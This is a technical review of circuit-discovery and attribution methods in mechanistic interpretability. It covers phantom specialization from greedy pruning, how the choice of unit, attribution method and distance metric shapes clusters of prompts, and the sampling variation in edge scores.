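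The universal core can't fully perform the task by itself, especially in the larger models, so Makou and colleagues added each band's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. In the other models, between 81% and 96% carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

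This test is less demanding than it sounds. The added edges seem to include everything outside the universal core, although Makou and colleagues describe them as specific to one band, because in every model the gain equals the difference between the full circuit's accuracy and the core's. Many of those edges appear in three or four conditions, and one would expect them to help everywhere.

A better test keeps only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models larger than 70M, this majority core closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Edges found in only one condition added almost nothing, and just 1% of them appeared in all three extractions, so they probably don't hold a separate mechanism for rare or common words.

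The shared edges also make sense as a copying mechanism. Induction heads copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token after it. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attend from the end of the prompt to the answer in this way, and all 25 belong to the universal core.

Two results fit the account less well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarer bands average about 83% on their own bands, while common-word circuits score 71.7% on those bands, a loss of 11 points. The gap is 4 to 9 points in the three models from 160M to 1B. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This is plausible, but it means that a common-word circuit cannot fully replace a rare-word one.

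The other result is a small average advantage for edges tested on their own band. It was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues regard it as a side effect of ablating with corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set the ablated edges to zero. But the three largest models had almost no accuracy under zero ablation, so an advantage could hardly have shown up in them. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, which was not statistically significant but leaves a small real effect possible.

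### Swapping internal states between bands

Makou and colleagues also tested the full models with interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used on lists. They replaced the residual stream at the final token with the one from a second prompt and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time. The average success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between swaps within a band and swaps across bands. They conclude that the models' internal representations are interchangeable across frequencies.

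The swap succeeds only at the final token and in late layers. In the three smallest models, the experimenters made the swap at the last layer, after which the prediction depends only on the vector they replaced. The swap therefore had to reproduce the second prompt's answer whenever the model could answer that prompt correctly. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap. The experiment shows that the models store a finished answer in the same format for rare and common words, but it reveals little about how they find that answer.

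Word frequency does affect how the models reach the answer in one respect. Makou and colleagues read off each model's best guess after every layer, and in all five models it settled later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B the delay was about seven of the 24 layers, and they could not identify its cause.

### How pruning creates the differences

Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialization for circuits that look specialized for certain inputs but show no matching difference in what they compute. They trace it to redundancy in the model combined with greedy pruning. ACDC is greedy because it tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place and never revisits a decision.

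Suppose two edges, A and B, carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC uses a threshold of 0.00063, the value used for Pythia-1.4B, and happens to test A first.

- **Common words.** Removing A changes the output by 0.00060, so ACDC deletes it. B is now indispensable and stays.
- **Rare words.** Removing A changes the output by 0.00066, so ACDC keeps it. B is now dispensable, and ACDC deletes it.

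The circuits share neither edge, although the model did the same thing both times. Each deletion also changes the results of later tests, so one marginal decision can affect many others.

If this explanation is right, the edges that vary between conditions should be the marginal ones. Makou and colleagues checked this by ranking all edges with EAP-IG, which scores edges without deleting any, and keeping as many of the top-ranked edges as the ACDC circuit had. This excluded between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition, compared with 20% to 32% of the universal core.

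This supports the view that ACDC picks one of many workable subgraphs. These experiments don't establish whether the model also has several independent routes, each of which it could use alone.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level evaluation keeps the edges in the circuit and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a circuit includes one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation leaves all 200 working.

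Testing at source level rather than edge level inflated the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's universal core by 85 percentage points, from 0.12 to about 0.97. In Pythia-70M the inflation was 22 points. The universal core is deliberately incomplete, so these figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary circuit. But they show how a transfer test could succeed because of edges that the discovery method never selected. Two circuits with the same components but different edges would get identical source-level scores.

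The high source-level score also indicates that most of what the model needs for copying runs through components that all five conditions share, even where the selected edges differ.

### A control with two known mechanisms

A method that never detects specialization would also have produced these results. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

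Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse. Makou and colleagues therefore knew, before they looked for any circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. A circuit scored 0.999 on its own rule and 0.58 on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

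This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference in mechanism, but it is an easy case because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. A pretrained model might use two mechanisms that share most of their components, and the control doesn't show that the tests would separate those.

### A second task and the limits of the tests

Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the next word should be "are". As before, the edges outside the core helped across bands, and 94% to 99% of their benefit carried over. A majority core also matched the full circuits almost exactly. In Pythia-410M, circuits still had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band.

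The replication supports the claim that circuits transfer between bands. It gives less support to the claim that circuits differ between bands, because they overlapped about as much between bands as within one. In Pythia-410M, they overlapped more between bands (0.69) than within one (0.63). Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the direction in which circuits transferred better reversed in four of the five models.

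For the copying task, Makou and colleagues estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an average own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could easily miss a smaller advantage. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so it can't detect when two bands use the same edge at different positions. A check with EAP-IG showed a slight but systematic difference of this kind.

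The frequency experiments also didn't test for differences in the features or signals that pass along a shared edge. Franco and colleagues found their clearest evidence for two ways of doing IOI in the signals arriving at head 9.9, so the experiments don't contradict that finding.

### Nearly separate circuits for the same prompts

A more extreme result comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, who deliberately searched for different circuits on the same task. Their method learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges:

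$$
L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)
$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges in the model, $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the current probability of keeping edge $e$. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero, so the circuit must work without the rest of the model.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of accurate circuits had similarities between 0.05 and 0.11. Differences between prompts can't explain the low overlap, because both circuits in a pair are for the same task.

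Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' contributions. Forty edges have more than a trillion subsets, and many of these must have nearly the same sum. The sums don't have to match exactly, because if the top answer leads by a margin $\gamma$, any circuit that shifts every logit by less than $\gamma/2$ gives the same answer. The proof leaves out the model's normalization layers and assumes that contributions stay approximately linear. It shows that alternative circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them.

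Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the alternatives are active during normal operation. Their own measurements give some reason for doubt. When they removed the first IOI circuit and kept all the other edges, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289, so one might expect that circuit to keep working if it were an independent mechanism. Perhaps edges outside both circuits interfered with it, or it depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first.

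Another experiment supports the second explanation. Chen and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits until 11 edges remained, and these still gave over 90% accuracy. Three edges, running from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, gave 86.7%. Large circuits can therefore have low overlap and still share a small common core.

The three edges also illustrate redundancy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

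The training objective also affects how similar the circuits are, since more circuits can satisfy a looser requirement. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a similarity of 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the task right, compared with 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

### Whether this undermines clusters of attribution profiles

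Greedy pruning is a problem mainly for clusters built from pruned circuits. EAP-IG scores every edge with the rest of the model intact, so no deletion can make edge B indispensable. If A matters slightly more for rare words, its score rises slightly. Makou and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99 between the EAP-IG scores of different bands, even though the ACDC circuits overlapped by as little as 0.37. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a few strong edges can dominate a cosine and these scores are averages over many prompts.

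Some clustering methods reintroduce a cutoff. In DCD-Cluster's lists of zeros and ones, a weak edge near the cutoff can be a one for one prompt and a zero for another. But this doesn't change the decision on any other edge, and the clusters were similar without the cutoff. The attention threshold in ACC++ can also include a marginal signal for one prompt and exclude it for the next.

However, random flips would tend to blur clusters. Small differences could create a clean division by name order only if they tipped the choice the same way for nearly every prompt in a group.

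Clusters based on full scores can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a model has two equivalent routes and sends more of the signal through one on ABBA prompts and through the other on BABA prompts. The profiles would record this correctly, and the prompts would form two real clusters, but both routes might perform the same computation. Attribution can also respond to details irrelevant to the task. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, EAP selected different edges.

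One way around this is to group circuits by what they can do. Kisako and colleagues measured the faithfulness of each task circuit on every task, then clustered the circuits by their scores. The relationships between tasks were broadly stable across five models. Phantom specialization can't create such groups, because two interchangeable circuits would have the same scores even if their edges differed. But the method needs a circuit for each group of prompts, so it can only test clusters that another method has already found.

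### Why failures in both directions are harder to explain

If two circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, each should work on the other's prompts. Hanna and colleagues used this reasoning in 2024 when they compared circuits across tasks by running them as well as measuring their overlap. Overlap alone can't show whether two circuits are interchangeable. Rai and colleagues found average similarities of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of one task, and some of those circuits failed to transfer. The frequency circuits mostly transferred well, but their similarities were in much the same range.

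If transfer fails in only one direction, the result still fits the phantom account, as with the rare-word and common-word circuits. When it fails in both directions, each circuit lacks something that the other group needs, so the two circuits aren't interchangeable. Circuit size probably doesn't explain the pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because they gave every circuit the same share of the model's edges.

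Even so, the model might have a common mechanism that neither circuit captured. For example, it might have one route that works only for ABBA prompts, another that works only for BABA prompts, and a third that works for both. Circuit discovery could return the first route for ABBA and the second for BABA. Each circuit would then fail on the other type of prompt, even though the model has a route that works for both.

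GPT-2 small may use different circuits for the same computation in indirect object identification (IOI). The three-edge circuit handles most prompts when the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, are combined. When Chen and colleagues prohibited those edges, they no longer found a good circuit for the mixed prompts, with average accuracy at 52.3%, but they still found sparse, accurate circuits for each order alone.

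A more direct test would remove each circuit from the otherwise intact model and check whether performance drops only on that circuit's group of prompts. Makou and colleagues confirmed the two mechanisms in their control this way, although they removed whole groups of components. If performance dropped equally on both groups of prompts, the circuits would probably depend on something shared. If it dropped on neither, a third route or a backup might be carrying out the computation.

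## How the unit, the attribution method and the distance metric shape the clusters

Researchers can use a removal test only on groups they have already found, and those groups depend on the analysis as well as on the model. Before clustering, they must choose what to score (heads, edges, neurons or something else), how to estimate the scores, and how to measure the distance between two prompts' scores. If another reasonable choice would have grouped the same prompts differently, a mismatch with the task labels may be due more to the choice they made than to the model.

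Clusters based on attention heads can differ from clusters based on neurons without either being wrong, because a model can use the same heads but different neurons for two prompts. Most attribution methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, the effect of patching, so when they disagree, at least one is often inaccurate. To choose a distance metric, the researcher has to decide which differences in attribution should count, because the scores don't determine that.

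### Components and neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared units on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easier and harder science questions of the ARC benchmark. They used 1,000 prompts per task and five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored each prompt at the level of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and at the level of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

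A prompt's circuit $C_i$ is the top 10% of units by score. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ prompt circuits. Reuse is the part of an average prompt circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$
\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}
$$

High reuse means that the same units keep recurring across prompts. To test whether they are special to the task, Li and Subramani set a circuit's units to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after removing the circuit of task $B$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, the specificity gap is

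$$
\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.
$$

For example, if addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 35 points without each of the others, the gap is 25 points. The results below are for $P$ = 50% and include a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP).

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
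| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few neurons recur across prompts. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

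The small number of MLP blocks explains part of the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads. Each of its prompt circuits contains 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. For IOI the average is about 22. If the MLP blocks in each circuit were picked at random, each block would appear in about 85% of the circuits, every block would pass the 50% threshold, and reuse would be around 93%. The measured reuse for this model is 91% to 100%. The strictest threshold, which counts only components that appear in all 1,000 circuits, gives better evidence of consistency. Across all models and tasks, these components still make up 38.5% of an average circuit, while random selection would leave almost none.

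EAP-IG's small specificity gap in Gemma probably has a similar cause, since a model with nearly all its MLP blocks set to zero would do badly at almost anything. RelP selects more heads in this model, and its gap is 13.1 points, compared with 0.4 for EAP-IG.

### What the unit would do to a clustering

Li and Subramani didn't cluster prompts, but their figures suggest what clustering would produce. With components as the unit, a prompt's top-10% profile in Gemma mostly shows which few MLP blocks are missing from it. Any clusters would depend on those omissions and on a handful of heads. Prompts from different tasks could easily be grouped together because they need the same general-purpose components, which would look like evidence that the model treats two human-labeled tasks as one.

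The same attention head can attend to different kinds of tokens in different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sends 34% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. A component profile gives this head a high score in each of these tasks but doesn't record which tokens it attends to.

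When the unit is the neuron, every prompt may look unlike every other. A prompt circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24,000 neurons. For the harder ARC questions, only 173 neurons appear in at least half the prompt circuits, compared with 6,874 for the questions about colours. The colour questions follow one pattern while the ARC questions range widely, so how often neurons recur may partly reflect how varied the text is. Clustering neuron profiles could produce many tiny groups, or groups that depend on a small set of neurons tied to the wording.

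But low reuse can also occur when a task contains several groups of prompts, each with its own consistent mechanism. Suppose a model had three mechanisms for a task, each with its own neurons and each used for a third of the prompts. No neuron would reach the 50% threshold, so reuse would be zero, even though the same neurons recurred in every prompt within each third. Li and Subramani read low reuse as a lack of consistency, which is reasonable for their question of whether one circuit describes the task, but it doesn't rule out several groups. They tried thresholds from 50% upwards. Lower ones would be informative here, because in the example reuse would jump from 0 to 100% as the threshold fell below a third.

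Li and Subramani's experiment with features suggests that prompts may not fall into three clear groups, at least for IOI. They repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features). Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and specificity was about the same for both. On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name vastly less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that pick out the indirect object differ from prompt to prompt. If so, feature profiles might cluster by template or by name even if the model finds the indirect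 object the same way in every cluster.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits usually failed on other tasks even though their nodes were heads and whole MLP blocks. Their unit was the edge, which is finer than the component. The tests also differ. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit and ablated everything else, whereas Li and Subramani removed the circuit and kept everything else. A circuit can look specific under the first test and general under the second. Suppose two tasks need the same ten edges and each also needs five of its own. Keeping only one task's circuit fails on the other task, because that task's own five edges are missing. Removing either circuit harms both tasks, because it removes the ten shared edges.

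### When two attribution methods disagree

RelP scores a component $c$ by the same kind of product as EAP-IG, a change in activation times a slope:

$$
\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{rep}}(x')}{\partial a_c}
$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's output, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the log-probability of the right answer. RelP computes the slope with a modified backward pass that treats the attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. It takes the slope at the corrupted prompt, so it estimates the effect of patching clean values into the corrupted run. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching corrupted values into the clean run.

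RelP freezes the attention patterns, which matters for a task like IOI because some heads in the known circuit help by steering later heads away from the repeated name. RelP assigns no attribution to a component for changing where a later head attends. ACC++ has nearly the opposite limitation, because its edges record only what causes attention, not what a head then copies. EAP-IG's gradient covers both effects. A split that appears under ACC++ could therefore vanish under RelP without an error in either method.

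EAP-IG and RelP often disagree. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same prompt. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks and about 0.38 between RelP circuits for different tasks. Differences in circuit size explain little of the low overlap between methods. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit has 57 components and the RelP circuit has 47, so their similarity could have been as high as 0.82. Clustering circuits from both methods together would probably separate them first by method, not by task.

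Still, two methods can identify different components and sort the prompts in the same way. Task-level results give some evidence of this. Under both methods, component circuits overlap most for related tasks, such as the two sets of ARC questions, and both methods show the contrast between components and neurons. A proper test would cluster the same prompts under each method and compare the groups.

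Rai and colleagues come closer to this with GPT-2 small, whose size let them patch every edge. They used EAP-IG, exact patching and plain EAP to find circuits for variants of IOI, then tested each circuit on another variant. The score in brackets in the table is for the circuit the same method found on the target variant.

| Transfer | EAP-IG | Exact patching | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA circuit on BABA prompts | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.94) | 0.20 (0.12) |
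| BABA circuit on ABBA prompts | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.93 (0.87) | −0.25 (−0.12) |
| Names circuit on letter prompts | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.62 (0.90) | 0.29 (0.40) |
| Letters circuit on name prompts | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.94) | 0.42 (0.07) |

With both EAP-IG and exact patching, transfer works in one direction between the name orders and in neither direction between names and letters. So the strongest sign of two mechanisms in GPT-2 doesn't come from error in the gradient estimate.

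The EAP column is hard to interpret because most of its circuits don't work even on their own prompts. Across all the variants and models that Rai and colleagues measured, 17 of 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on their own variant, compared with none of the 69 EAP-IG circuits. They warn that differences between such weak circuits are not evidence about mechanisms, and the same caution should apply to clusters. Before clustering a method's profiles, it makes sense to check that its highest-ranked edges can do the task.

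### What each distance ignores

Once every prompt has a profile, the clustering algorithm needs a distance. Here are the scores of three invented prompts on the only four edges of a toy model:

- A = (10, 1, 1, 0)
- B = (10, 0, 0, 1)
- C = (1, 10, 10, 0)

A and B both depend heavily on the first edge. A and C use the same three edges, but in very different proportions. The distance metric determines whether A is grouped with B or with C.

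| Measure | What it ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Overall size of the scores | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Angle | Overall size of the scores | 10° | 78° |
| Euclidean distance | Nothing, but large scores dominate | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| Rank correlation of absolute scores | Sign, and the gaps between scores | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard similarity, 99% of the total | Sign and size, except for the cut-off | 0.25 | 1 |
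| Jaccard similarity, 80% of the total | Sign and size, except for the cut-off | 1 | 0 |

For the Jaccard rows, the researcher keeps the smallest set of edges whose scores add up to a given share of each prompt's total. At 99%, A's set contains all three of its edges, because the largest two account for only 11 of its total of 12, or 92%. C's set is identical to A's. B's set contains its first and fourth edges, so A and B share one edge out of four.

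At an 80% cut-off, A keeps only its first edge, which reaches 10/12, or 83%. B keeps only that same edge, while C keeps its second and third, so A and B are now identical and A and C share nothing. A is closer to B for any cut-off up to about 91%, and closer to C for any above about 92%.

The correct grouping depends on the mechanism. A belongs with B if the first edge does the computation and the small scores are noise. It belongs with C if the mechanism needs all three edges and their relative scores vary with something incidental, like the choice of names. A researcher would have to intervene on the edges to find out which is the case.

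The measures also treat sign and size differently. If the first edge worked against the right answer in B, its score would be −10. The cosine between A and B would drop to −0.99, but neither Jaccard similarity nor the ranking of absolute scores would change. Doubling all of A's scores does not change the cosine or the Jaccard sets, but the Euclidean distance between A and its doubled copy is 10.1, much more than the distance between A and the unchanged B. Total attribution tends to grow with the effect of corrupting the prompt, so Euclidean distance on raw scores may sort prompts by how much the corruption changes the answer.

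Cosine distance (one minus the cosine) and angle always rank profiles in the same order of nearness, but they space the distances differently. Doubling the angle from 10° to 20° multiplies cosine distance by about four. This difference can change the result of any algorithm that averages distances, such as average linkage.

Ranks, which Wu and colleagues used for their two-dimensional map of prompts, do not depend on size or require a cut-off. But most of the ranked edges hardly matter, and a Euclidean comparison counts a move from rank 20,000 to 20,100 as much as a fall from rank 1 to 101.

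In their clearest case, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the two groups on the rank-based map matched the two groups in the grid of Jaccard similarities, which they computed from only the strongest edges of each prompt. Ranks and overlaps have different weaknesses, so this match makes it less likely that the split is a product of one metric.

### How weak edges get into a profile

Jaccard similarity depends on the size of the sets as well as their contents. A circuit of 100 edges that lies inside a circuit of 400 has a similarity of only 0.25 to it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving every prompt the same target number of edges, chosen so that the average circuit reproduces the model's behaviour reasonably well. However, this adds weak edges to the circuits of prompts that need few. DCD-Cluster instead sets the cut-off as a share of the total, which lets the size vary.

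That variation may cause problems. In a separate analysis of how the scores are spread over the edges, Wu and colleagues found that the many weak edges hold a larger share of the total on prompts where the change from corrupted to clean input has only a small effect on the output. The trend held well across the templates of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They attribute it to what they call selective contribution scaling, in which a stronger response scales up the important edges much more than the unimportant ones.

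They didn't study clustering, but a cut-off based on share of the total would turn this trend into a difference between profiles. For example, suppose two prompts use the same two strong edges, and each prompt also has ten weak edges scoring 0.02.

- **Strong response.** The strong edges score 10 each, and the total is 20.2. The two strong edges hold just over 99% of it, so only they count.
- **Weak response.** The strong edges score 1 each, and the total is 2.2. Reaching 99% takes both strong edges and nine of the weak ones.

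The two sets have 2 and 11 edges and a Jaccard similarity of 0.18. The cosine similarity of the two profiles is above 0.99 because the strong edges dominate both. Jaccard could therefore separate prompts by the model's confidence, which often differs between variants of the same task. For example, a longer list or an extra name can make the model less certain without changing how it finds the answer.

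### The metric behind DCD-Cluster

DCD-Cluster uses the 99% cut-off, so its authors had to choose a way of comparing the resulting sets. Rai and colleagues tried Jaccard distance on them, and cosine and Euclidean distance on the scores without a cut-off. They preferred Jaccard because it gave higher silhouette scores. For one prompt, the silhouette score is

$$
s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}
$$

where $a$ is the prompt's average distance to the rest of its own group, and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score for a clustering is the average over all prompts. It rewards groups that are compact and far apart, whatever they have in common. A clean division by punctuation would score better than a blurred division by mechanism.

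In the toy prompts, two contradictory groupings both get almost perfect silhouette scores, so the score is little help in choosing between them. Grouping A with B under cosine distance gives A a score of 0.98, and grouping A with C under Jaccard distance at the 99% cut-off gives A a score of 1.

Silhouette scores from different metrics may also not be comparable. If every distance within a group is 0.5 and every distance between groups is 0.8, the score is 0.375. Squaring all the distances raises it to 0.61, although the groups and the order of the distances stay the same. Rai and colleagues report that the cut-off makes little difference to their results, but also that the metrics without it produced lower silhouette scores. These findings can both be true if removing the cut-off changed how distance was measured but barely changed the groups.

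There is a further complication. The clusters in the main results come from k-means on profiles that principal component analysis (PCA) had compressed to 20 numbers, and k-means doesn't use Jaccard distance. It looks for the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ that minimise

$$
\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\sum_{i \in G_j}\lVert \tilde s_i - \mu_j \rVert^2
$$

where $\tilde s_i$ is the compressed profile of prompt $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the mean of group $j$. This is squared Euclidean distance. For two lists of zeros and ones, before compression, it equals the number of edges that appear in one list and not the other.

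That count can differ sharply from Jaccard distance. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 900 differ in 200 edges, and so do two circuits of 100 edges that share none. The Euclidean distance is the same for both pairs, but the Jaccard distance is 0.18 for the first and 1 for the second. Euclidean distance will therefore tend to place large circuits far apart and small ones close together. If weak responses produce large circuits, they could also affect the clusters in this way.

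The compression also affects the clusters, because PCA keeps the directions in which the profiles vary most. An edge that appears in a share $p$ of the lists has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 if half the prompts use it and less than 0.05 if 5% do. PCA also favours many edges that vary together over one that varies alone. It therefore suits a balanced mixture of two variants, since edges specific to one variant appear in about half the lists. A mechanism that serves only one prompt in twenty is much less likely to survive the compression unless it involves many edges.

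None of this shows that the published clusters are wrong. Names and letters separated exactly in all three models, and the transfer tests gave separate evidence that the two differ. In pilot runs, varying the number of compressed dimensions from 5 to 50 also made little difference to the silhouette score. But the preference for Jaccard distance can't support those clusters, because the algorithm that produced them minimised a different quantity.

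### Heads, edges and directions in ACC++

Franco and colleagues use Jaccard distance directly, with average linkage, so their trees don't have this mismatch. Their results may depend more on the unit, because they label each edge with the singular direction that carries the signal.

A made-up example shows how labeling each edge with a direction could change the clusters. Suppose every prompt has a circuit of 150 edges, and any two prompts share 120 of them. The similarity is 0.67 for every pair, so the prompts don't form clusters. Now suppose the directions also match on 84 of the shared edges if two prompts have the same name order, and on 36 if they don't. If an edge counts as shared only when its direction also matches, the similarity is 0.39 for prompts with the same name order and 0.14 for prompts with different orders, so the prompts cluster by name order.

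Adding directions also makes all the circuits look less alike and gives noise more chances to affect the clusters. A signal spread evenly over two directions might pass the attention threshold through one direction on one prompt and through the other on the next. More directions therefore don't guarantee clearer groups. But the signals arriving at head 9.9 differ between the name orders, so in GPT-2 small the directions probably carry some information about the order.

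The choice of unit can affect how many circuits a researcher reports. A researcher who looked only at heads would see head 9.9 copying the name in both orders and might report one circuit, while one who looked at signals could report two. The multilingual prompts also share most of their components, but in mGPT the tree of signals splits first by name order and then by language.

The attention threshold could also change the tree. Franco and colleagues set it at 2.5 times even attention for the English prompts and 1.5 times for the multilingual ones. Running both experiments at both values would show whether the groups depend on the threshold.

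### Checks on whether a grouping survives

The most direct check is to rerun the clustering with other reasonable choices and compare the groups. For GPT-2 small, one could score the same IOI prompts with EAP-IG, with RelP and, on a subset, with exact patching, then cluster each set of profiles by cosine distance and by Jaccard distance at cut-offs of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The adjusted Rand index measures how much two clusterings agree beyond chance. The number of groups should stay fixed, because choosing it is a separate problem.

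A split that survives most of these changes is probably a property of the model. A split that appears with only one unit may still be real, but any claim about it should specify the unit. A split that appears at a 99% cut-off but not at 95% probably comes from weak edges.

To check for simpler explanations of each cluster, the researcher can also record every prompt's length, the number of edges that passed the cut-off, the total attribution and the model's logit difference. If these numbers predict cluster membership well, the profiles may be sorting prompts by difficulty or length. Comparing only prompts with similar logit differences would then show whether any of the grouping remains.

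Prompts whose correct grouping is already known are a better basis for choosing a metric than the silhouette score. The small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained on two rules would suit this purpose, because removing components had already confirmed which parts served which rule. A good pipeline should separate the two rules and find no stable division among prompts that follow one rule and differ only in their random tokens. Passing both tests would justify some trust in a metric, although mechanisms in a large language model may overlap much more.

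Finally, the specificity gap works for clusters as well as for tasks. One would find a circuit for each cluster, remove it from the intact model, and check whether accuracy falls more on that cluster's new prompts than on other clusters' new prompts. Once the clusters are formed, the result doesn't depend on the distance metric. The choice of unit still matters, because removing whole MLP blocks would harm every cluster and hide any difference between them. It also matters which units are removed. In the IOI experiment with features, removing the units that most prompts shared had no effect on accuracy, so a cluster's circuit could seem irrelevant when the important features vary from prompt to prompt. Removing each prompt's own top-scoring features as well would guard against that mistake.

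## How many clusters there are and how many prompts it takes to find them

A grouping that stays the same when the unit, method and metric change can still depend on which prompts the researcher collected. Another sample might move the boundaries between clusters or suggest a different number of them, because attribution scores vary a good deal between prompts of the same task.

### Variation between prompts of one task

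Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery like an opinion poll. Each edge $e$ has an average importance over all the prompts that the task could include,

$$
\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big],
$$

where $S$ is the exact effect of patching the edge on prompt $x$ with its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$. The researcher sees only a sample of prompts and uses the sample's mean as an estimate of $\mu_e$.

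Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and on "greater-than" (completing a sentence with a later year) showed how much $S$ varies across prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half the mean. With EAP, the fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model and the prompts, and the approximation adds more.

Some of this variation may reflect the groups that clustering is meant to find, though someone who wants one circuit per task will regard it all as noise. Suppose an edge scores 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the standard deviation is half the mean, a ratio that Méloux and colleagues often found. An edge whose scores spread smoothly around 1 can have the same ratio, so we can't tell from the size of the variation whether the prompts form groups.

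The choice of corrupted prompt also adds variation to the profiles. In IOI, the researcher replaces the second "John" with a random name, and a different random name would give a somewhat different profile. A quick check is to score each prompt with several replacement names. If profiles of the same prompt differ about as much as profiles of different prompts, there is little basis for clustering.

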